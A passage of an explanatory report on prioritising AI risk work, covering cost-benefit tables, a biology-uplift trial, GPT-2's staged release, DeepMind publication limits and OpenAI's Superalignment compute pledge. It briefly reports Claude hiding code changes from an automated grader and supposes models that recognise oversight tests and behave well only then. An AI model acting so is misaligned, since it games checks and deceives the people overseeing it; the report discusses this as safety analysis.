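Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good that one more person or dollar does. Importance corresponds to probability times size in the shorter formula, and the other two factors make up the share that a team removes. Suppose 100 people work on a problem and each 1% increase in staff solves 0.2% of it. A new team of five is a 5% increase and solves 1%. If 1,000 people already work on it, the same team is a 0.5% increase and solves only 0.1%. Someone who has already lowered the share to account for crowding would count it twice by marking the project down again.

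### Three projects and one free team

Suppose a company has one team free for a year. The team could reduce the bad advice a chatbot gives distressed users, make it harder to get a model's help with a biological weapon, or study how to keep control of much more autonomous systems. The numbers below are invented, and a unit is the same amount of harm in every row.

| Project | Probability | Size of harm | Share removed | Value |
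|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 100% | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Medium-term | 5% | 100,000 | 3% | 150 |
| Long-term | 2% | 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| Long-term, with a lower probability | 0.5% | 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

The long-term project ranks first if the probability of its harm is 2% and last if it is 0.5%. It ranks below the medium-term project at any probability under 1.5%, and few people could say with confidence whether the true probability is above or below that.

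Published estimates differ by almost as much. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) lists a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, Toby Ord's estimate of about 10% for a catastrophe from unaligned AI this century, and another survey with an average of 18% for an existential catastrophe. With the other numbers in the table unchanged, all three would put the long-term project well ahead. But they don't cover the share of the risk that one team could remove, which is just as much of a guess. If that share is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, even an 18% probability gives a value of only 180, and 5% gives 50.

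Other philosophers doubt the reasoning behind the high estimates. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the argument that AI systems with almost any goal will find power useful, and will therefore take it from humanity. He thinks the usefulness of power isn't enough to show that they would take it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Someone who expects a catastrophe therefore has to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would accept disempowering everyone. Thorstad notes that such doubts affect how much priority immediate harms from AI should get relative to distant ones.

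Part of Thorstad's case is that language models understand moral limits. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. Its answer is fairly weak evidence of what a model will do. Anthropic (2026) saw Claude hide code changes from the automated system that graded its work during some training exercises. Still, cheating on a test is very different from disempowering humanity, and a planner who accepts only half of Thorstad's argument might reasonably lower their estimate from 2% to 0.5%.

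When the ranking depends on one uncertain number, it can be worth spending time to learn more about that number first. Suppose the company thinks 2% and 0.5% are equally likely to be right. The average, 1.25%, gives the long-term project a value of 125, so the company chooses the medium-term project, worth 150. If a study could settle the question first, the company would choose the long-term project if the answer were 2% (worth 200) and the medium-term project if it were 0.5% (worth 150), for an average of 175. The study is worth up to 25 units, which is a sixth of what the team would otherwise achieve, or about two months of its year. Real studies rarely settle such a question, so most would be worth less than that.

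### Urgency and work that serves two horizons

The table compares doing each project this year with never doing it. A team can often do one project this year and another the next, so the company also needs to know how much value each would lose by waiting. Suppose that protections against misuse take time to build, and that a team starting next year would remove 1% of the medium-term harm instead of 3%. The value of that project would fall from 150 to 50. Suppose also that the long-term project, if delayed a year, would remove 0.09% of the long-term harm instead of 0.1%. Its value would fall less, from 200 to 180.

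If the team does the long-term project first, it achieves 200 + 50 = 250 units over two years. If it does the medium-term project first, it achieves 150 + 180 = 330. The team should start with the medium-term project, although the table ranks it second.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that, other things being equal, it is generally better to work earlier and to focus on risks that might come early, because nobody knows when each risk will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on these risks in future. It also argues that people may be investing too little in the possibility that AI comes soon, even if that is relatively unlikely, because there would be no time to prepare later.

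The example can show how an unlikely case might matter most. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the dangerous systems arrive within three years. A year of work might remove 0.3% of the harm in that case, but only 0.05% if they arrive later, because many other researchers will have had time to help. Weighted by probability, the average is the 0.1% in the table, and the early case contributes 0.06 percentage points of it.

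Some projects reduce more than one risk. A monitoring tool built to catch people who misuse a model might also catch a model that acts against its instructions. If the medium-term project also removes 0.03% of the long-term harm, it gains 60 units, and its total of 210 is slightly higher than the long-term project's. With the lower long-term probability, it gains only 15 units, but its total of 165 still ranks first. A company unsure of the probability therefore has good reason to prefer a project like this. Amodei mentioned that Anthropic's work in 2023 included a trial process for sharing risks and remedies with other AI companies, which was meant to help with short-term risks while the companies looked ahead to later ones.

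A side effect can also count against a project. If the long-term team has to build a more capable model for its experiments, and this raises the probability of the medium-term harm from 5% to 5.1%, the company has to subtract 100 units from the project's value, which halves it.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A company can sometimes repair a harm after it happens. A bank can refund customers it overcharged because of a biased model. Suppose a company could later repair half of the short-term harm in the worked example. The remaining harm would be 500 units, and the short-term project would be worth 50 instead of 100. Deaths in a biological attack can't be reversed, so a similar discount doesn't apply to them.

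The harm from extinction has to include everything people lose afterwards, which depends on how long humanity would have lasted if it had survived this danger. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends an earlier model of this question and varies assumptions such as how long the effect of reducing a risk persists. If there is an even chance that another catastrophe would soon have destroyed that future anyway, the long-term harm in the example falls from 10 million units to roughly 5 million, and the project is worth 100. A company that has already included the lost future in its 10 million units should not add a bonus for irreversibility, since that would count the same loss twice.

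Irreversibility also matters because a company can use a recoverable failure to improve its estimates, but not a permanent loss of control. This makes a mistake in the bottom rows of the table worse than one in the top row, though the effect is harder to put into the formula.

### Research that may finish too late

The formula credits a team with reducing a harm even if its results arrive after the harm does. In 2014, Ord examined how the value of work on existential risk depends on when people do it. He considered serial depth, which favours starting early because some research has to be done in sequence, and hiring more staff at the end cannot make up for a late start. He also considered nearsightedness, which favours waiting because people cannot see clearly what will help long before a problem arrives.

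Suppose the company can choose between two long-term projects. The first is the one in the table, which takes a year. The second is a more fundamental research programme that takes six years. It would remove 0.2% of the harm for each year of the team's time, twice as much as the first project, but only if the team finishes before the dangerous systems arrive. The company then revises its forecast of their arrival from about ten years to about four. It also raises the probability of the harm from 2% to 3%, because everyone has less time to prepare.

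| Project | Systems expected in ten years | Systems expected in four years |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2% × 10,000,000 × 0.1% = 200 | 3% × 10,000,000 × 0.1% = 300 |
| Six years | 2% × 10,000,000 × 0.2% × 90% chance of finishing = 360 | 3% × 10,000,000 × 0.2% × 20% chance of finishing = 120 |

The shorter forecast makes the long-term risk more urgent and raises the value of the quick project by half. It also cuts the value of the slow project by two thirds, because the team will probably run out of time. The argument that "AI is coming sooner, so we should do more long-term research" can therefore hold for the quick project but not the slow one. The 20% allows for the possibility that the forecast is too short. If the company were certain of four years, the slow project would be worth nothing.

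Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to know which forecast date is right, and that people should take this uncertainty into account when they divide up the work. The same danger can also require different work depending on when it might strike. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives the example of climate change, where a disaster in the next ten years would probably come from unforeseen feedback effects rather than the gradual build-up of industrial emissions.

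Diminishing returns are another reason for a company with several teams to spread them across projects. If one team removes 0.1% of the long-term harm and a second team on the same problem removes only another 0.05%, the second team adds 100 units and would do more good on the medium-term project. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* presents a formal model for finding how much to spend each year on research and on influence. The model assumes a single funder who only wants general AI to turn out well, whereas a company also has users to protect this year and products to sell.

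### Very small probabilities of vast harm

The formula is also open to the objection known as Pascal's mugging, because anyone can make a project rank first by naming a large enough disaster. A fourth project in the example might address a harm of a thousand trillion units that has a one in a billion chance of happening. If the team removes 0.1% of that harm, the project is worth 1,000, five times as much as the next best. If the chance is really one in a trillion, the project is worth 1. A company could not learn from any experiment or historical record which probability is right, yet its choice between them would decide what its staff work on all year.

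Price's reply, that researchers' probabilities for a catastrophe are not tiny, answers the objection for the risk as a whole. It works less well for a single team, whose chance of preventing the catastrophe is much smaller. In the original example, a team that removes 0.1% of a 2% risk has a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, if removing a share of the harm means lowering the catastrophe's probability by that share.

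But people accept odds like these in other safety work. An engineer who improves one part of an airliner will probably never prevent a crash, and nobody thinks the airline is foolish to pay for the work. The airline can estimate the benefit from records of past flights and failed parts, but a company estimating the risk of extinction from AI has no such records. So it seems reasonable to include a small probability in the calculation when someone can explain how the harm would happen and point to evidence for the steps. A probability that nobody can defend should not determine the ranking just because it is multiplied by an enormous number. Companies mostly avoid the problem by setting thresholds for dangerous abilities, which don't require an estimate of the total harm.

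### Amodei's biology forecast and what happened

The medium-term row depends on a forecast, and Amodei's 2023 forecast about biology is now old enough to check. He saw a substantial risk that, between July 2025 and July 2026, AI systems without added safeguards could "fill in all the missing pieces" of making a biological weapon.

The best direct test took place at the start of that period. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants had to teach themselves five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that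 normally block dangerous biology questions turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it. Before the trial, subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and materials to use.

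AI may still have helped. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people completed the core tasks that, if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The forecasters had expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial can't really rule that out. Their clearer mistake was underestimating how hard the work is for beginners, with or without AI.

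The trial also supplied a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But its participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and later models are more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

Anthropic had been more cautious about one of the models in the trial, Claude Opus 4. Its *System card* (2025) for the model reports that the company could not rule out significant help with such weapons and released the model under stricter safeguards. The two findings are compatible, because failing to rule out an ability is much weaker than showing that it exists.

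By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new weapon. Amodei's forecast is closer to the lower threshold. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached that threshold, partly as a precaution. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, another model from that month, the company said it was difficult to be fully confident that any model passes the lower threshold.

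The higher threshold requires a harder ability than the one Amodei forecast, and Anthropic has not found that any of these models reaches it. The company judged that Opus 5.5 falls short because the model struggled to produce new ideas and made scientific errors that non-specialists did not notice. Anthropic had called its assessment of the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

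In November 2026 the company again judged that a new model, Mythos 5.2, was below the higher threshold. In test results quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but none of the resulting reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that nobody has said what result would have crossed the threshold, and he isn't convinced that the tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic's assessment of that earlier model also rested mostly on tests run with people, in which the model showed poor strategic judgement and weak ideas.

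Amodei seems to have been right about the direction, but his date seems to have been too early, or is at least unproven. Mid-2025 models did not fill in all the missing pieces for beginners. By September 2026, Anthropic was acting as though its models could supply much of what a person with basic training lacks, but no trial like Hong and colleagues' supports that for the newer models. The absence of an AI-assisted biological catastrophe is weak evidence either way, because Amodei forecast what would happen without safeguards, and the companies added them.

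A company that plans on such a forecast should therefore write down a probability, a date and an observation that would change the forecast. The forecasters in the trial gave percentages, so anyone can see how far off they were, whereas Amodei's "substantial risk" would fit almost any result. Evidence also arrives late. Hong and colleagues finished their experiment in August 2025 and published it the following February, by which time the companies had newer models.

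Since a company often has to act before it knows how serious a risk is, it helps to choose protections it can adjust. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, the company deliberately launched Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. This kept legitimate biologists from using the model for their work, but let Anthropic release it for other purposes. Anthropic used narrower safeguards when it later released Sonnet 5.5, which it judged to be much less capable than Opus 5.5 of developing new weapons.

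## Publishing decisions on GPT-2 and at Google DeepMind

A company can tighten or loosen the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but it loses that control once other people have downloaded a model or read a paper. It therefore has to weigh the risks before it publishes. One compromise is staged release, which OpenAI tried in 2019 with its language model GPT-2.

### What OpenAI withheld in February 2019, and why

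OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. A model that does this well can also write, by adding one likely word after another. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) showed GPT-2 continuing an invented news story about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The model added details such as a biologist from the University of La Paz and a valley with a natural fountain. GPT-2 wrote more coherently at such length than any earlier model, but it made odd mistakes, such as describing fires under water, and only about half of its attempts were reasonable even on familiar topics like Brexit.

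AI researchers usually put a trained model online with the paper about it, so that others can check the results and build on them. OpenAI published a paper, some code and a small version of GPT-2, with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It withheld the full model, the training code and the training data. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

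OpenAI staff gave two reasons for holding back GPT-2, according to *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. They feared harm from misuse, which could have started within weeks, and they wanted to establish a habit of caution before models became much more dangerous. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered staff asking whether they had built "deep fakes for text". People told Cameron not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018. A month or two after the elections, he used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit and was startled by how good it was.

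Cameron also called the decision "a symbolic thing". He thought researchers had to start changing their publishing habits while doing so still seemed like "a big joke", or they wouldn't be ready in five years, when it would matter. Another reason for the decision was that OpenAI's staff expected Google to release its models in the usual way and wanted to raise the subject first. In January 2019, Google researchers had mentioned writing long, realistic articles as an exciting use of a related model.

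The two reasons can lead to different decisions. A company worried only about misuse should release the model once it finds little danger or others offer an equivalent, while one that wants practice has a reason to finish the procedure even if the model turns out to be harmless.

### The four stages and what OpenAI measured

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions one at a time. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the process, give the dates and sizes:

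| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Also published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples written by all four versions, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

Between stages, OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied how readers responded to the text, the Middlebury Institute studied extremist misuse, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection.

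At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article. They generated 20 continuations with each model size and showed readers the best three or four. In one group, 72% of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones, OpenAI reported in August. A careful propagandist might pick the best samples by hand, but a spammer would want to automate the work, so they ran a second study in which a script screened the samples. They combined readers' ratings of clarity, accuracy and believability into one score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Readers often noticed errors but explained them away.

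OpenAI cited the small gap between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. This is a fair point, since anyone could already use the 774-million-parameter version. But by the same reasoning, a company could release a series of models, each only slightly more persuasive than the last, and end up releasing a very persuasive one. The larger increase, from 6.07 to 6.72, came with the version OpenAI had released in August.

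OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time. The company thought a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, and a calculation shows why. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector is right about 95% of each kind. It will flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 genuine ones, so about five out of six flagged posts will be genuine. With 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and only 990 genuine ones.

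Attackers can also make detection harder. When OpenAI gave GPT-2 extra training on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detectors fell from about 84% to 76%. The Middlebury researchers used extra training on extremist writing to make the model produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Websites can partly make up for weak detectors by checking other signs, such as how quickly an account writes or how many accounts share an IP address.

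OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring public forums where people had organised disinformation or harassment before. It found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but nobody writing the software to do it. The talk had declined by mid-May, and those involved showed little technical understanding. By November OpenAI had "no strong evidence of misuse". That could mean the model was never very dangerous, that withholding it had worked, or that the capable attackers were somewhere OpenAI couldn't see. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged the last possibility, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

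Withholding the full GPT-2 model did little about bias, because users of the second-largest version were already exposed to most of it. OpenAI's tests for gender, racial and religious bias found no significant difference between the two versions. When asked to continue a sentence about a criminal, for example, GPT-2 usually described a man.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. A student at the Technical University of Munich decided against publishing a copy after talking to other researchers, but two master's students at Brown University published theirs. By November, other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI finished the staged release anyway, explaining that it wanted to give the field a complete test case, which was by then the main reason left for waiting.

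### The critics and OpenAI's replies

Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) described a largely negative reaction from academics who work on language. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was looking for publicity. EFF, a digital rights non-profit, objected that a few journalists had used the full model before the research came out, and that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" had followed. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) described a theory that OpenAI expected a dangerous model to attract more coverage, which would make its safety work look more valuable. Cameron's account suggests that staff were sincerely worried, but they could also have welcomed the attention.

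Hugh Zhang of Stanford argued for releasing GPT-2 in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He separated destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but people who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a doctored picture. He therefore thought the best protection against fake text was to tell as many people as possible that it exists. He also doubted that anyone could misuse GPT-2's samples directly, since they contained errors. The unicorn story, for instance, says the animals are named for their single horn and then describes them as having four.

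Zhang thought secrecy would slow research, because scientists would have to rebuild a model before improving it. He also thought that nobody could check surprising results, and that other laboratories might follow OpenAI's example and stop sharing. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date. The staged release came fairly close to that, although OpenAI never fixed the date in advance.

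Zhang's argument about Photoshop depends on people quickly becoming sceptical about the right things. The Cornell readers who explained away errors are a bad sign, and a public that distrusts everything will also distrust accurate news. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to Zhang in The Gradient, disputed the common assumption that wider access to AI is good in itself.

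Others thought the delay was pointless because the model was easy to copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced the Brown copy and pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to reproduce. Vanya Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because such models were the best tools for recognising their own output. OpenAI's results partly contradict this, because its best detector used a smaller model of a different design. Since May, any researcher had also been able to train a detector on the samples that OpenAI published.

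OpenAI already knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time for a discussion. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI researchers Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage said the company wasn't highly confident that people would use GPT-2 more for good than for harm. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the decision by saying that people who one day build artificial general intelligence will need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release wasn't very useful for a model so easy to copy, but agreed that it might set a precedent.

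Other developers followed GPT-2's staged release to some extent. The developers of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, also released theirs in stages, and in 2023 *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* noted that some experts still recommended the method. It also reported that in 2022 the company Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a server before publishing the model, and someone leaked the model 12 days later. A staged release therefore needs good security. It can also weaken the caution it is meant to encourage, because people who think the first warning was exaggerated may ignore the next one.

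### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders

OpenAI described the February decision as "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Under this practice, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the developer first, waits for a fix, and then tells everyone. Some of OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security when they argued that openness helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether lessons from that field apply to AI.

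Publishing research helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. It does little for those who could have found it themselves, or who can't understand or use it. Defenders also benefit only if they didn't already have the knowledge, and only if a fix exists that is practical for them to distribute.

Publishing software flaws does well on this test, because attackers often find the flaws anyway, programmers can usually write a repair within weeks, and an automatic update delivers it to everyone. Publishing a design for a uranium centrifuge does very badly, because it helps a country build a bomb but does not help anyone build a shelter. Shevlane and Dafoe think publishing AI research often does worse than publishing software flaws, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive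 on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software update cannot change that. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases.

They also considered the common excuse for publishing that someone else will soon publish the same thing. If every lab reasons this way, none will hold anything back. They suggested that researchers instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

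Applying the test to GPT-2 suggests that publishing a model has different effects from publishing the idea behind it. A trained model helps people who can't afford to train their own, while an idea helps experts who could build the system once they knew what to try. OpenAI mainly obstructed people with little money or skill by withholding the model, and Solaiman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about whom the staged release affected. This was sensible protection against spam, but OpenAI published the paper on the first day. The paper showed that an existing design worked much better with over ten times as many parameters and over ten times as much data, and OpenAI expected further gains from more of both. By August, Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

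OpenAI withheld the part that mattered for misuse that year, but what it published probably mattered more in the long term because it encouraged other companies to build larger models. OpenAI acknowledged a version of this difficulty in its announcement, writing that the methods were so basic to AI research that nobody could control them without slowing the whole field.

Shevlane and Dafoe's test covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out the scientific and economic benefits of publishing and how open research lets outsiders see what a laboratory is working on. A paper that fails the test may therefore still be worth publishing.

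### Google DeepMind's rules on papers

Google DeepMind has a long tradition of open research. More than two million researchers have used AlphaFold2, for which DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and his colleague John Jumper won the Nobel Prize in chemistry (Sherwood News, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). But in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former research scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025).

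*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the scientists described a need for several approvals and a six-month embargo on papers that the company considered "strategic". ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some papers never appeared. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher who could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper now. Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on the design it introduced. A former researcher complained that DeepMind now cared more about products and less about publishing results for the public good.

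Blocked papers that showed Google's models performing worse than others caused particular concern, as did a blocked paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that the company had stopped the ChatGPT paper because it might look like hostile retaliation. A person close to DeepMind disputed this, telling the newspaper that DeepMind doesn't block papers on security flaws and regularly publishes them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaws. DeepMind said its new policies would still allow its teams to publish and contribute to research.

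These accounts come from a few people, most of them unnamed, so they don't show how often DeepMind blocks papers or how many of the blocked papers concerned safety. But the sources agree that commercial value had become a reason to delay publication.

A related dispute became public in November 2026. Many DeepMind employees in London had signed contracts that forbid them to criticise the company, in some cases for life. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration among them. One employee argued that the public has a right to know about a technology changing so fast, and that people often learn of harm only when staff speak out (InternetUA, *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ*, 2026, citing the Washington Post). Google responded that it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has already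 changed the contracts of new staff. The researchers want it to change the old contracts too (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind*, 2026).

The contracts are separate from the embargo, but they can make its effects worse. If a company delays a paper about a danger and the researchers who wrote it can't criticise the delay, outsiders may not find out that the paper exists.

### Commercial secrecy and secrecy for safety

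Suppose researchers at a large company discover a much cheaper way to train a model. A reviewer might delay the paper out of concern for safety, because careless developers could use the method, or out of concern for profits, because a competitor could. Either way, the paper appears six months late and the company explains very little, since a detailed explanation would give away the method. A reviewer may also have both concerns, and a company that has already decided to keep something secret for profit loses nothing by mentioning safety too.

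The same ambiguity affects access to models. OpenAI made GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, available through an online platform rather than as a download. This arrangement allows a company to cut off users who misuse the model and to charge the others for access.

Outsiders can still look for signs of whether a company is withholding research for safety or for other reasons. A result showing that a company's model performs worse than a competitor's is unlikely to help an attacker, so a company that blocks it is probably protecting its reputation. Written rules are also evidence. OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 partners required them to submit each manuscript for review 30 days before sending it to a publisher, but OpenAI could refuse permission only on safety grounds. According to the Financial Times report, DeepMind's embargo depended on whether the content was strategic, a criterion that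 is at least partly commercial.

What a company does during a delay can also help show whether the purpose is safety or commercial advantage. A dangerous method doesn't become safer after six months unless somebody uses the time to prepare a defence, whereas a six-month lead over competitors is valuable in itself. OpenAI spent the nine months of the GPT-2 release testing detectors and looking for misuse. This doesn't prove that safety was its only motive, but it gave other people results they could check.

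### Why it matters what a company withholds

The effect of secrecy on long-term risk depends more on the kind of research withheld than on the company's motive. If a company keeps a better training method to itself, competitors will probably take longer to build more capable systems, which gives researchers more time to learn how to control them. A six-month embargo delays competitors by at most six months, and by less if another laboratory makes the same discovery. The company can also use the method to speed up its own progress. But on the whole, withholding capabilities research should reduce long-term risk somewhat, even if the company does it only for profit.

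Withholding safety findings increases risk. For example, five companies might use the same test to check whether their models obey human supervisors, and one of them might discover that models can recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts. If that company publishes, all five can replace the test. If it doesn't, the other four will keep trusting a test that doesn't work, and any of them might release a system that nobody can control, which would harm everyone, including the company that withheld the finding.

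In its 2018 charter, OpenAI distinguished safety research from its other research. It expected to publish less for reasons of safety and security, while "increasing the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". An embargo on strategic research can also cover safety research, because a safety method can be commercially valuable. Training on human feedback, for example, was alignment research that helped to make ChatGPT a successful product. A company that delays publishing everything useful to a competitor will therefore delay some of the safety research that competitors most need.

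Some safety findings are also dangerous to publish, such as a way to make a chatbot ignore its safeguards. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's test, there is a good case for telling the chatbot's developer privately and publishing after the repair, because the developer can repair a chatbot on its own servers for all users at once. If the disputed ChatGPT paper described a weakness of this kind, six months would normally have been more than enough time to repair it. The case is weaker for an open-weight model, because the developer can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

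The hardest findings to handle are weaknesses that nobody yet knows how to fix. Publishing one exposes today's users to attack, but keeping it secret leaves fewer people to look for the fix that later systems will need. A company can compromise by sharing the finding with a limited group of outside researchers, as OpenAI did with the larger versions of GPT-2. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, writing for Lawfare, praised that arrangement because secrecy otherwise favours large institutions over small ones. But it was laborious because OpenAI had to negotiate each agreement in detail, and Solaiman and colleagues warned that every additional partner made a leak more likely.

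## OpenAI's promise of computing power for long-term safety

Before a company can decide whether to publish safety research, it needs the staff and computing power to do it. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, called Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It also made an unusually specific promise to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then on the problem. OpenAI closed the team ten months later.

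### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's argument in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) starts from the main weakness of human feedback, the training method behind ChatGPT. People could not reliably judge the work of a superintelligence, a system much smarter than they are, so they might reward a plan whose dangers they had missed. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and could lead to human extinction, and admitted it had no way to control such a system.

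OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems. The team would first build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align more capable systems. Before trusting this automated researcher, the team needed three things:

- a way to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, partly by having other AI systems help with the judging
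- automated searches for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble inside the model
- a test of the whole process, in which the team would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods caught them

This work takes a lot of computing power, so the promise mattered as much as the hiring. OpenAI wrote that it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem "over the next four years". It also wrote that this was in addition to its existing work on misuse, disinformation, bias, addiction and other harms. As described, the long-term project would take nothing away from users in 2023.

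### Why "secured to date" matters

OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date" in July 2023, a fixed amount that becomes a smaller share as the company's total grows. Many readers probably took the promise to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI would use until 2027. The headline in the South China Morning Post described the mission as using up a fifth of the company's computing power.

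The phrase "over the next four years" is also ambiguous. Someone familiar with the team told Fortune that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20% (Kahn, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year adding up to 20%, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the rest in the fourth year.

Suppose that OpenAI's chips could do 100 units of work a year when it made the promise, and that this capacity doubled each year after the first. The growth rate is invented, but the three readings are the ones Kahn's source described:

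| Year | OpenAI's total | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit a year, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Second | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Third | 400 | 5% | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| Fourth | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| All four | 1,500 | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

A reader expecting a fifth of the running total would have counted on 300 units over the four years, but the most generous reading of the actual words gives 80, and the other two give 20. OpenAI's real growth has been very fast. Goldman (2025) describes a later deal with the chip company AMD for roughly six gigawatts of computing capacity, about three times what the Hoover Dam can generate. None of that capacity would count towards a promise about computing power secured by July 2023.

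Fixing the amount is defensible, because a company can't know what it will own in four years and a research team may have no use for a fifth of a much larger total. But OpenAI could have said how many chips it meant.

### What the team received

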